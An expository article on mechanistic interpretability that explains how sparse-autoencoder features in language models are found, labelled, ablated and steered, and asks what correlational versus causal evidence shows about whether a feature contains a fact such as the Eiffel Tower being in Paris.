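# Does a Feature's Activation Show That It Contains a Fact? Correlational and Causal Evidence in Interpretability

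## How features are found, labelled and edited in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. In language models, researchers usually analyze *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers, or sometimes a single artificial neuron, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. They normally name a feature after the texts on which it is active, so a feature that is active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge is called "the Golden Gate Bridge feature".

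Such a name rests on a correlation between text and the feature's activity, but people often take it to mean that the feature affects what the model writes about the bridge, that the model ordinarily relies on the feature, or even that the feature contains the model's knowledge of the bridge. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe causal claims that go beyond their evidence as a recurring problem in the field. To judge what the evidence supports in a given case, one has to know how researchers find a feature, how they label it, and what they change when they edit it.

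### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model takes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers (a vector) that each layer updates. These numbers are the model's *activations*. The model computes them anew for each text, using *weights* that were set during training and don't change between texts.

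The vector that runs through the whole stack at one position is the *residual stream*. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to the stream instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once that layer's attention module has added its part. Attention moves information between positions, which is how the vector at "Tower" can come to reflect the "Eiffel" before it. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one weight matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function (for example ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers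 in between are the MLP's *neurons*. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs are often where a model retrieves factual knowledge.

Because every part of the model adds to the stream, the vector at a given layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This sum contains information about the word itself, its grammatical role, the topic, and perhaps a preliminary guess at the next token. Separating these is difficult.

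Single neurons are the obvious place to start looking for features. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in very small networks. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature's direction overlaps slightly with the others. One of the toy networks represented five features in two dimensions. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, but they can be spaced 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. If one feature is on at strength 1, a neighbour that is off reads about 0.31 (the cosine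 of 72 degrees) instead of 0, and a threshold of that size removes the false signal. If both of a feature's neighbours are on, however, it reads 0.62 while it is off, and the threshold is too low to remove the signal. The arrangement therefore suits *sparse* features, which are rarely active and so rarely active at the same time. Superposition also accounts for polysemantic neurons, because each neuron's axis overlaps with several feature directions.

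Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own, as Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, researchers need some other way to find them. The most common tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector h, with d entries, into a longer vector

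z = f(h)

with m entries, one for each feature. In the standard design f multiplies h by a weight matrix, adds a constant and applies ReLU, so every entry of z is zero or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = b + Dz

Here b is a fixed offset, each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's activity on the current token. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective as

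L = E[ ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z) ]

where E is the average over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, Ω(z), penalises activity, most simply by adding up the entries of z, and λ sets how much accuracy the training will give up for sparsity. A direct count of active features would be the more natural penalty, but a count does not change smoothly as the weights change, so it gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. Researchers also have to close a loophole. Training could halve every entry of z and double every column of D, which lowers the penalty and leaves the reconstruction as it was. They prevent this by fixing the columns at length 1 or by including the column length in the penalty. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries of z.

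The objective contains no term for meaning, and none for what the rest of the model does with h. Training therefore doesn't guarantee recognisable features, but the evidence that they often emerge is fairly solid. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Randomly chosen features were significantly easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. The features also mostly did not duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of those sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

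Something is always left over. The *error term* is whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild:

e = h − (b + Dz)

In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The unmodified model's later layers use the full activation h, which includes the part the reconstruction misses.

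The dictionaries also have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE, so the lack of a feature for something does not show that the model lacks the information. Dictionaries also vary between training runs, since another run might divide up the activations differently. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE design on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features come out the same, and that mainly the rare or context-specific ones vary.

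### How a feature gets its label

An SAE gives each feature a direction and a number for its activity on each token, but no *label*. To write one, researchers run the model and the SAE over a large body of text, record each feature's activity on every token, and collect the passages where the feature is most active. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 passages for each feature. A person, or more often another language model, then reads the passages and writes a short description of what they share. Researchers can then score the description, for instance by how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text.

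A feature's label best describes its strongest activations. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet were nearly all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The size of the SAE also affects how narrow a label can be, so a researcher might find a "landmarks feature" in a small SAE and an "Eiffel Tower feature" in a larger one. The SAE with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, while the 4-million SAE had two and the 34-million SAE had eleven more specific ones. The 1-million SAE also had a feature for monuments and popular tourist attractions, which was active on the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel.

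### Reading and editing activations

Besides labels, four techniques come up constantly.

- A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations, such as whether a review is positive. It leaves the model's own computation alone.
- *Ablation* removes a feature's contribution while the model runs, by setting the feature's activity to zero or to an average value.
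- *Steering* adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations.
- *Patching* replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another run. In *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models encode causation and antithesis, the researchers run a model on a base prompt, swap in the activation from a source prompt at one layer and token position, and look at the effect on the model's preference between two possible answers.

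Editing a feature through an SAE needs some care because of the error term. The naive way is to encode h into z, change the entry of interest to get a new vector z′, decode it, and put b + Dz′ back into the model. But this also deletes e. If the output changes, nobody can tell whether the feature was responsible or the missing error. The remedy, as Lamsiyah and colleagues set it out, is to add the error back:

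h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The offset and the error cancel, and only the intended change remains.

For example, suppose activations have two entries, and a dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and offset b = (1, 1). The model produces h = (4.5, 5.8) and the encoder returns z = (0, 1, 5), so the first feature is off, the second has activity 1 and the third has activity 5.

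- The features contribute Dz = 1 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 5).
- The reconstruction is b + Dz = (4, 6).
- The error is e = (4.5, 5.8) − (4, 6) = (0.5, −0.2).

We ablate the third feature by setting z′ = (0, 1, 0). This changes h by D(z′ − z) = −5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−3, −4), so h′ = (1.5, 1.8). The naive edit gives b + Dz′ = (1, 2), which differs from h′ by the reconstruction error.

The difference is easiest to see when the edit changes nothing (z′ = z). The formula that keeps the error returns h = (4.5, 5.8), and the model runs as before. The naive formula returns (4, 6), so the model's output may shift even though no feature has changed. An experimenter who skipped this check could attribute the shift to the feature they were studying.

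Steering uses the same formula in the other direction. Raising the third feature from 5 to 10 adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and gives h′ = (7.5, 9.8). Templeton and colleagues steered this way by fixing, or "clamping", a feature's activity at a chosen value at every token position and leaving the error unchanged. Even with the error unchanged, the model might never produce the edited vector on real text, so experiments need further controls for this.

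### Three kinds of causal question

Joshi and colleagues sort these techniques by the kind of question they address, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactual. Labels and probes address association, or whether two things go together. Ablation, steering and patching address intervention, or whether changing one thing changes another. A counterfactual question concerns one particular case. For example, given that the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", what would it have written on that same run if its layer-5 activations had been those it has for "The Colosseum is in"? Evidence of one kind does not settle a question of the next kind. Patching can carry out the Colosseum swap, but Joshi and colleagues hold that a full counterfactual answer also needs an account of how the model's inner variables depend on one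 another. This requirement matters more when the claim is about a concept, such as the tower's location, because researchers then have to show that the vector stands for that concept and nothing else. It may seem too strict for a single swapped vector, since they can rerun the same prompt with nothing else altered.

The Eiffel Tower is also a convenient test case. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, looked for a feature to steer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model with 32 layers, and found one at layer 15 whose most activating texts refer to the tower. "Eiffel Tower" is a reasonable label for it, but those texts don't show whether the feature also contains the fact that the tower is in Paris. Its activity on them could look the same if it stored the link between the tower and the city, if it only marked the subject so that later layers could retrieve the city, or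 if no later layer used it to retrieve the city.

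## What it would mean for a feature to contain a fact

These possibilities are easy to confuse because "contains" can stand for several different relations. A *fact*, here, is a subject, a relation and an object taken together, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Someone who reports that a feature contains this fact could be making any of four claims:

- *Response*: the feature's activity goes together with the content in the text. This is true if the feature is more active on passages that express the content than on passages that do not.
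- *Effect*: changing the feature's activity changes the model's output, for example the probability of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in".
- *Carrying*: in the unedited model, the content reaches the output through this feature. On ordinary text, the activity has to differ when the content differs, and later layers have to turn that difference into a different output.
- *Storage*: the feature's own weights hold the link between the subject and the attribute, here between the tower and the city.

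None of these entails the next, as a toy model shows. Suppose a, b and c are the activities of three features in the residual stream, and a later layer computes the score for "Paris" as

score = 2 + 4a + 0b + 5c

Features a and b are both 1 on passages about the Eiffel Tower and both 0 on all other passages. Feature c is 0 on every passage. The score is therefore 6 on passages about the tower and 2 elsewhere.

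Features a and b have identical activation records, so a researcher going by their top passages would give them the same label. But setting a to 0 on a passage about the tower lowers the score from 6 to 2, while setting b to 0 leaves it at 6, because the later layer gives b no weight. The response claim therefore holds for b, but the effect claim fails. For c, the effect claim holds, since setting c to 1 raises the score from 6 to 11. The response claim fails because c never varies on ordinary text, so nothing about the tower can reach the output through a *dormant* direction like this one.

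Feature a carries whether the passage is about the tower. The link from the tower to Paris is in the weight of 4, which belongs to the layer that reads a, so a carries the subject without storing the fact. If a were an MLP neuron whose incoming weights picked out the tower and whose outgoing weights favoured "Paris", the neuron's own weights would hold the link. An SAE feature's encoder and decoder weights are not part of the model, so a claim that such a feature stores a fact has to be about the model's weights that write to the feature's direction or read from it. Storing a fact doesn't guarantee carrying it either, because a model could hold the same link in two places and take its answer from only one of them.

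*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews the idea that models encode properties as directions, similarly distinguishes *representation formation* from *representation use*. It writes formation as x → emb(x), from the text to the activations, and use as emb(x) → y, from the activations to the output. A response claim concerns only formation, and an effect claim concerns only what follows an edit to emb(x). A carrying claim requires both steps to occur in the same run and for the same content.

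### Concepts and propositions

All four claims mention a "content", and it matters whether that content is a concept or a proposition. Chalmers (2025) distinguishes the two in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A concept, such as *Paris*, usually corresponds to a thing or a category of things, and is neither true nor false. A proposition, such as *Paris is the capital of France*, is true or false, and on one standard view it is a structure made of concepts. In Chalmers's example, if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, the system could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*.

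A fact is a proposition, so a feature that stands for the concept *Paris* doesn't contain one. Representing the right proposition isn't enough either, because a system can believe a proposition, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. For example, a model that reads a novel in which Lyon is the capital of France has to keep track of that proposition throughout the story, but we wouldn't say it has learned a fact about France.

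Chalmers also distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given time, from *dispositional* ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. For example, a person has a dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a neural network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. A feature's activity is therefore evidence about something occurrent, whereas the storage claim is about something that persists even when the model is processing unrelated text or not running.

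On this view, sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts than propositions. Chalmers allows that some features may correspond to propositions, and mentions one said to encode that a piece of code is unsafe, but he rules out a separate feature for every proposition. There are 10 billion possible triples of 10,000 subjects, 100 relations and 10,000 objects, far more than the roughly 34 million features in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. This argument from numbers is weaker for known facts. If each subject had one object per relation, only 1 million triples would be true, and a large dictionary could have a feature for each. But a model also has to process false, negated and new statements, which requires some way of combining concepts.

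Models can also apply a proposition to some questions but not to others. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model produced related outputs, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Someone who knows where the tower is can usually name the city given the tower and the tower given the city, so a claim that a model or a feature contains a fact should specify which questions the model or feature helps to answer.

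### The binding problem

If most features stand for concepts, a fact might involve several of them, such as "France", "capital" and "Paris". Being active together doesn't join these features into the fact that Paris is the capital of France. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) illustrates this with a red square and a blue circle. A person can tell this scene from one with a blue square and a red circle, although both contain the same colours and shapes. The *binding problem* is the problem of working out which attribute belongs to which object.

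The same thing happens with facts. "Paris is the capital of France and Rome is the capital of Italy" involves the same concepts as "Rome is the capital of France and Paris is the capital of Italy", so both sentences could activate the same set of features. The problem is easy to miss with a single triple such as *France*, *capital* and *Paris*, because the reader already knows how the three concepts fit together and supplies the connection without noticing. The three features could also be active on "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Paris was once the capital of France", neither of which states the fact.

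An SAE makes this harder to see because it reconstructs an activation as a sum of feature directions, and a sum doesn't show which features belong together. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a flat dictionary, from which we can infer little about how the features are related.

Language models must still bind concepts together, or they could not follow a simple description. They could use token positions, for instance by encoding both "red" and "square" at the same token, or they could tag concepts that belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models descriptions of a green square and a blue circle and found what they call *binding ID vectors* in the activations. The model adds matching vectors to "green" and "square" and a different matching pair to "blue" and "circle".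 It can then find the square's colour by matching the tags. Feng and Steinhardt observed this in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families.

The tags make it possible to decode whole propositions. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) set out to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from a model's activations on inputs such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Their method uses a separate probe for each kind of concept, such as names or countries, then combines the detected concepts into propositions by checking which ones share values in a part of activation space called the *binding subspace*.

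*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies models that read about objects moving in and out of boxes. It trains one set of probes to predict which of 100 objects the text has mentioned, and other sets to predict where the objects are at the end. In its worked example, the text mentions nine objects, including a jar that ends up in no box. A correct mention probe outputs "true" for the jar and a correct state probe outputs "not present", so the two kinds of content can differ. But on any text where nothing ever leaves its box, a feature that tracked mentions would look very similar to one that tracked locations.

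Binding can also fail in models that have the concepts. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which the word "food" is part of two bindings. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-32B, scored barely above chance, and several much larger ones often made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most of the models were nearly perfect when the same information came in separate sentences, so vocabulary did not cause the errors. The binding mechanism may also vary with the task. Studies of short lists had suggested that models retrieve bound items by position, so that a model answers "Who loves pie?" by finding where "pie" is in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this becomes unreliable for items in the middle of longer lists, and that models supplement it with other mechanisms.

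All these experiments concern facts that the prompt supplies. When a model has learned a fact during training, such as (France, capital, Paris), its weights could link the concepts. A layer could take in features for "France" and "capital" and output a feature for "Paris". Each feature would then represent a concept, and no single feature would contain the fact.

### Harding's criteria for representation

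Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an internal state represents something rather than merely varying with it. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns three widely accepted conditions from that literature into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activations h represents a property Z of the input if h carries information about Z, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

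The *information* criterion requires a probe that can predict Z from h on inputs outside its training set. A good enough probe guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the activations.

The *use* criterion needs an intervention. The experimenter edits the activations so that probes for Z become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. Harding would ideally want this to hold for every probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, since nobody knows how those layers decode the information. If the output then gets worse in the way expected from losing information about Z, the system was using that information. For example, an experimenter might remove information about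 whether the subject is singular when a model has to continue "The man with the children". A shift from 99% "is" and 1% "are" to 50% each would be good evidence that the model was using the information, but a shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not, even if the model scores worse, because the verb is still singular. Similarly, removing information about the Eiffel Tower's location should spread the probability over several cities. If the model instead stops producing cities, the edit has probably damaged something else.

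To test for *misrepresentation*, the experimenter tries to repair an error. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, has wrongly classified "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits an activation so that the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. Misrepresenting a property differs from not representing it, because an activation can only misrepresent a property if the wider pattern bears information about it.

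Harding includes this criterion because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. There is also an older philosophical reason, the *disjunction problem*, which Jerry Fodor raised and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses. Suppose a mental state occurs when a person sees a dog and occasionally when the person sees a fox in bad light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or badly lit fox" and is never wrong. A theory of representation therefore has to explain how a state can mean *dog* and sometimes occur in error. Similarly, the activation record of the Golden Gate Bridge feature alone is not enough to show whether the weak activity on other bridges is a mistake or the feature stands for something broader than its label.

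### Is the misrepresentation criterion needed?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the first two ideas and leaves out misrepresentation. In this account, a state represents a property of the world or the text if the state carries information about that property, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

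Yetman's main argument is that a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain a system's success, nor does inaccuracy by itself explain failure, because the outcome depends on how the system uses the representation. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will fail reliably, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do fine by staying on them. For Yetman, this removes the reason for a misrepresentation criterion. Yetman adds that knowledge is a mental state that represents but cannot misrepresent, since a person can only know what is true.

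The maps weaken Harding's motive for the criterion but do not show that it is false. The criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the highway map meets it easily, since most of its streets are in the wrong place. A better objection would be that the criterion seldom excludes anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for the paper's purposes, and Chalmers regards it more as a condition that any adequate theory of representation should meet than as a way to determine what a state represents.

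The criterion still has some practical value for facts. A fact can be wrong in a way that a topic can't, so anyone who claims that a feature contains one should be able to describe what an error would look like. There is also an easier test than Harding's. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) paraphrases the criterion as whether an experimenter can create a mistake by patching information from one input into the model's processing of another, so that the model treats the second input as having a property it lacks. This test doesn't require a natural error, but it is close to being a second test of the effect claim, and a dormant direction might pass it.

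Yetman's other disagreement with Harding is probably more important here. Harding's verdicts are relative to a task, whereas Yetman wants a representation to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city, not just the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. A feature might affect how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" but not which airport it recommends to a tourist visiting the tower. That feature would pass a test on the sentence but still be a poor candidate for containing the general fact that the tower is in Paris.

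### Information, usability and use

Some of these disagreements arise because different fields use "representation" to mean different things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the existing usages into three levels.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. Machine learning researchers commonly use the word this way, calling any intermediate activation a "representation" of the input.

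At Level 2, the information must be relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later parts of the system could read, or both. The retina's signals contain enough information to identify an object, but extracting it requires complicated further processing. Researchers usually count information as usable if a linear probe can read it.

At Level 3, a state counts as a representation only if the system uses it. Suppose a monkey watches moving dots and has to judge which way most of them are going. Many of its neurons may carry information about the directions of individual dots, but only those that influence the judgement count.

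The levels also treat errors differently. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, the area represents "faces or face-like objects", so its response to an outlet is not an error. At Level 2, the researcher can assume that the area's task is to recognise people, which makes the same response an error. At Level 3, the researcher starts from an actual mistake in behaviour and looks for the state that caused it.

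Meeting Level 3 does not settle what a feature contains, because a state can be in use while its content remains unclear. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and controls the snap at prey, but they still disagree about what the region represents. Baker and colleagues also do not rank the levels, which serve different kinds of research. Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature represents the tower at Level 1 because of the texts that activate it. It probably does so at Level 2 as well, since an SAE feature is a direction that a simple readout can follow, but showing that it meets Level 3 requires an intervention.

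### Four hard cases

The definitions are easier to judge when we apply them to awkward features. In each case below, suppose a researcher has proposed that the feature contains the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

**A feature may also be active on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome".** This counts neither for nor against the proposal until the researcher has found out what later layers do with the activity. At Level 1, the feature simply represents whatever the true and false sentences share, perhaps that the text is discussing the tower's location. On Harding's criteria, the verdict depends on which property the feature is supposed to represent. If the property is "this passage places the tower in Paris", the activity may be a misrepresentation, and lowering it should help the model continue the passage, say by making Italian surroundings more likely. If the property is where the tower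 really is, the activity is correct, and a model has to retrieve Paris to detect the mistake. Chalmers's distinction between attitudes applies here, since the passage asserts one proposition while the model may hold another.

Suppose a feature detects the word "Eiffel", which appears in 100 of 1,000 passages. Of those 100 passages, 40 say that the tower is in Paris, and none of the other 900 do. The uncertainty about whether a passage states this fact is H(Z) = 0.242 bits. Once we know whether the feature is active, the remaining uncertainty is 0.971 bits for passages with the word and zero for the rest, so on average H(Z | h) = 0.1 × 0.971 = 0.097 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.145 bits, or about 60% of the original uncertainty. The word detector would count as a representation of the stated fact at Level 1, even though it would also be active on "Gustave Eiffel was born in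 Dijon", which doesn't mention the tower.

The model may well use this detector to identify the subject, so ablating it could make "Paris" less likely, and the effect claim would then be true. But the feature carries a word, so the same ablation would also disturb answers about Gustave Eiffel, and probes for those other properties would detect the change. Harding's requirement that other information stay the same therefore counts against reading the result as evidence about the tower's location.

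A feature might be active for any well-known entity, such as the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum or a famous singer, and inactive for an invented name. If the model answers questions only about entities it recognises, this feature would help determine whether the model answers, but not which answer it gives. Ablating it could have a large effect on a question about the Eiffel Tower's location, changing the answer from "Paris" to "I don't know". The same ablation would also remove "Rome" from the model's answer about the Colosseum.

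The information criterion detects this only with suitable inputs. On a set of only famous landmarks, the feature is always on, so H(Z | h) equals H(Z) and the feature carries no information about which city a landmark is in. If the set also contains invented landmarks with no location, the feature carries some information about the label "Paris", because its activation rules out the invented ones. Features tied to a single entity, which some researchers call entity cells, are harder to judge because they do distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum.

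**The fact can be read from the feature, but no later layer reads the feature.** This description may be wrong, because the probe may supply the fact itself. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers had trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations which squares held black or white pieces, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this alone would be compatible with activations that held only the list of moves, if the probe had learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from the moves. Similarly, the activations for a landmark might identify only the tower, and the probe could have learned in training to associate the tower with Paris. This explanation is much less likely if the probe also succeeds on landmarks that were not in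 its training data.

If the feature passes that test, the response claim holds, but the effect and carrying claims still fail. Bogdan and Lindsey found information in Qwen3-32B that was readable in this way but that the model did not use to answer direct questions. The feature counts as a representation under Levels 1 and 2, but not under Level 3 or Harding's use criterion. Yetman's account does not settle the question, because Yetman treats its four conditions as together sufficient but does not commit to their being necessary. Which answer is useful depends on the purpose. An engineer building an external detector needs only readable information, so this feature would do. It would not help someone explain why the model answers "Paris", or change that answer.

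## What activation evidence measures

Researchers can test a response claim using only the feature's activation record, but they have to measure two frequencies in it. Suppose the feature is labeled "Paris". Its *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of passages about Paris on which it is active. Its *precision* is the share of the passages on which it is active that are about Paris. The two can differ greatly when the content is rare.

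For example, suppose a feature is active on 90% of passages about Paris and on 1% of all other passages, and that 0.1% of passages are about Paris. In a million passages:

- 1,000 are about Paris, and the feature is active on 900 of them.
- 999,000 are about something else, and the feature is active on 9,990 of them.
- The precision is 900 / (900 + 9,990) = 0.083.

Only about 8% of the passages that activate the feature are about Paris. Activation is still informative, since it raises the probability that a passage is about Paris from 0.1% to 8.3%, but "Paris" poorly describes what the feature usually responds to.

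A list of top examples can completely hide a feature's weaker activity on other subjects. Suppose a feature's activity is 10 on 900 passages about Paris and 1 on 9,990 passages about other subjects. The top 20 passages will all be about Paris, and a researcher would have to read 901 to reach the first exception.

Treating the weak activity as noise and counting the feature as active only above a threshold of 5 would raise the precision here to 100% without lowering the sensitivity. That is fine for someone who wants a Paris detector, but the vector that later layers receive also includes the weak activity, which in this example adds up to more than the strong activity (9,990 against 9,000). A response claim should therefore state the level of activity at which it holds.

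The top examples also depend on which texts researchers search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes an early example of this in neuron 221 of BERT's final layer. The neuron's top sentences in a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia suggested one meaning, those in a second dataset suggested another, and those in a collection of books suggested a third.

### Scoring a label

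Researchers usually have a second language model score how well each label predicts when the feature will be active. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad because it also covers many passages where the feature is inactive, while "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it misses the passages with "won't".

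Precision and recall swap when the label is used to predict the feature's activation. The share of active passages that fit the label was the feature's precision in the Paris example, but here it is the label's recall.

There are three common scores:

- In *simulation*, the scoring model predicts the feature's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.
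- In *detection*, the scoring model reads whole passages and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one.
- In *fuzzing*, the scoring model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active.

According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a label that names the right words but omits the context in which they activate the feature can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it is useful to have both scores.

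The choice of test passages matters at least as much as the choice of score. Suppose we test the label "Paris" from the earlier example by detection, with 50 active passages, 50 inactive ones and a scorer that never misjudges whether a passage is about Paris. The scorer gets practically all the inactive passages right. If the active passages are the 50 strongest, it gets those right too, and the label scores 100%. If we draw them at random from all the active passages, only 8% are about Paris and the accuracy drops to 54%, barely above guessing. If we draw them in proportion to their activity, 47% are about Paris and the accuracy is 74%. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which tests a transformer designed to have interpretable neurons, also draws active passages in proportion to their activity. Two papers could therefore report very different scores for the same label on the same feature.

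EleutherAI found that when a model wrote labels using only the examples that most strongly activated a feature, the labels were too narrow. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activation did better.

Random inactive passages are also a weak test of a label, because they rarely resemble what it describes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show this with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of the label is wrong. The usual simulation test at the time used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones, so it could detect the mistake only if at least one of the random five contained "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

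Huang and colleagues then tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. All had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. For each neuron, the researchers had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the label, and they separately collected sentences on which the neuron was active. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the sentences that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the sentences on which the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday". (Huang and colleagues also found almost no sign that the neurons affected the model's output as their labels suggested, but that is a separate question.)

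These were neurons. SAE features generally get better labels, but their scores also depend on strong examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores fell significantly when the test used only random text fragments. The SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

The obvious remedy for easy negatives is *hard negatives*, inactive passages that resemble the active ones. EleutherAI looked for them among passages that activate another feature of the same SAE with a similar direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same, using up to 50 hard negatives and 50 random ones per feature. For a fact, it would make sense to write hard negatives that each change one part of the triple. A feature labelled "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" should be inactive on "The Arc de Triomphe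 is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall", sentences that random passages would almost never include.

Even a careful score may not be repeatable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and measured the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 means the scores are perfectly repeatable, and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. When the only change was to draw new examples from the same collection of texts, the share for detection was 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other, and for simulation it was about zero. Rewording the label mattered far less, with shares of 0.82 and 0.93 for detection.

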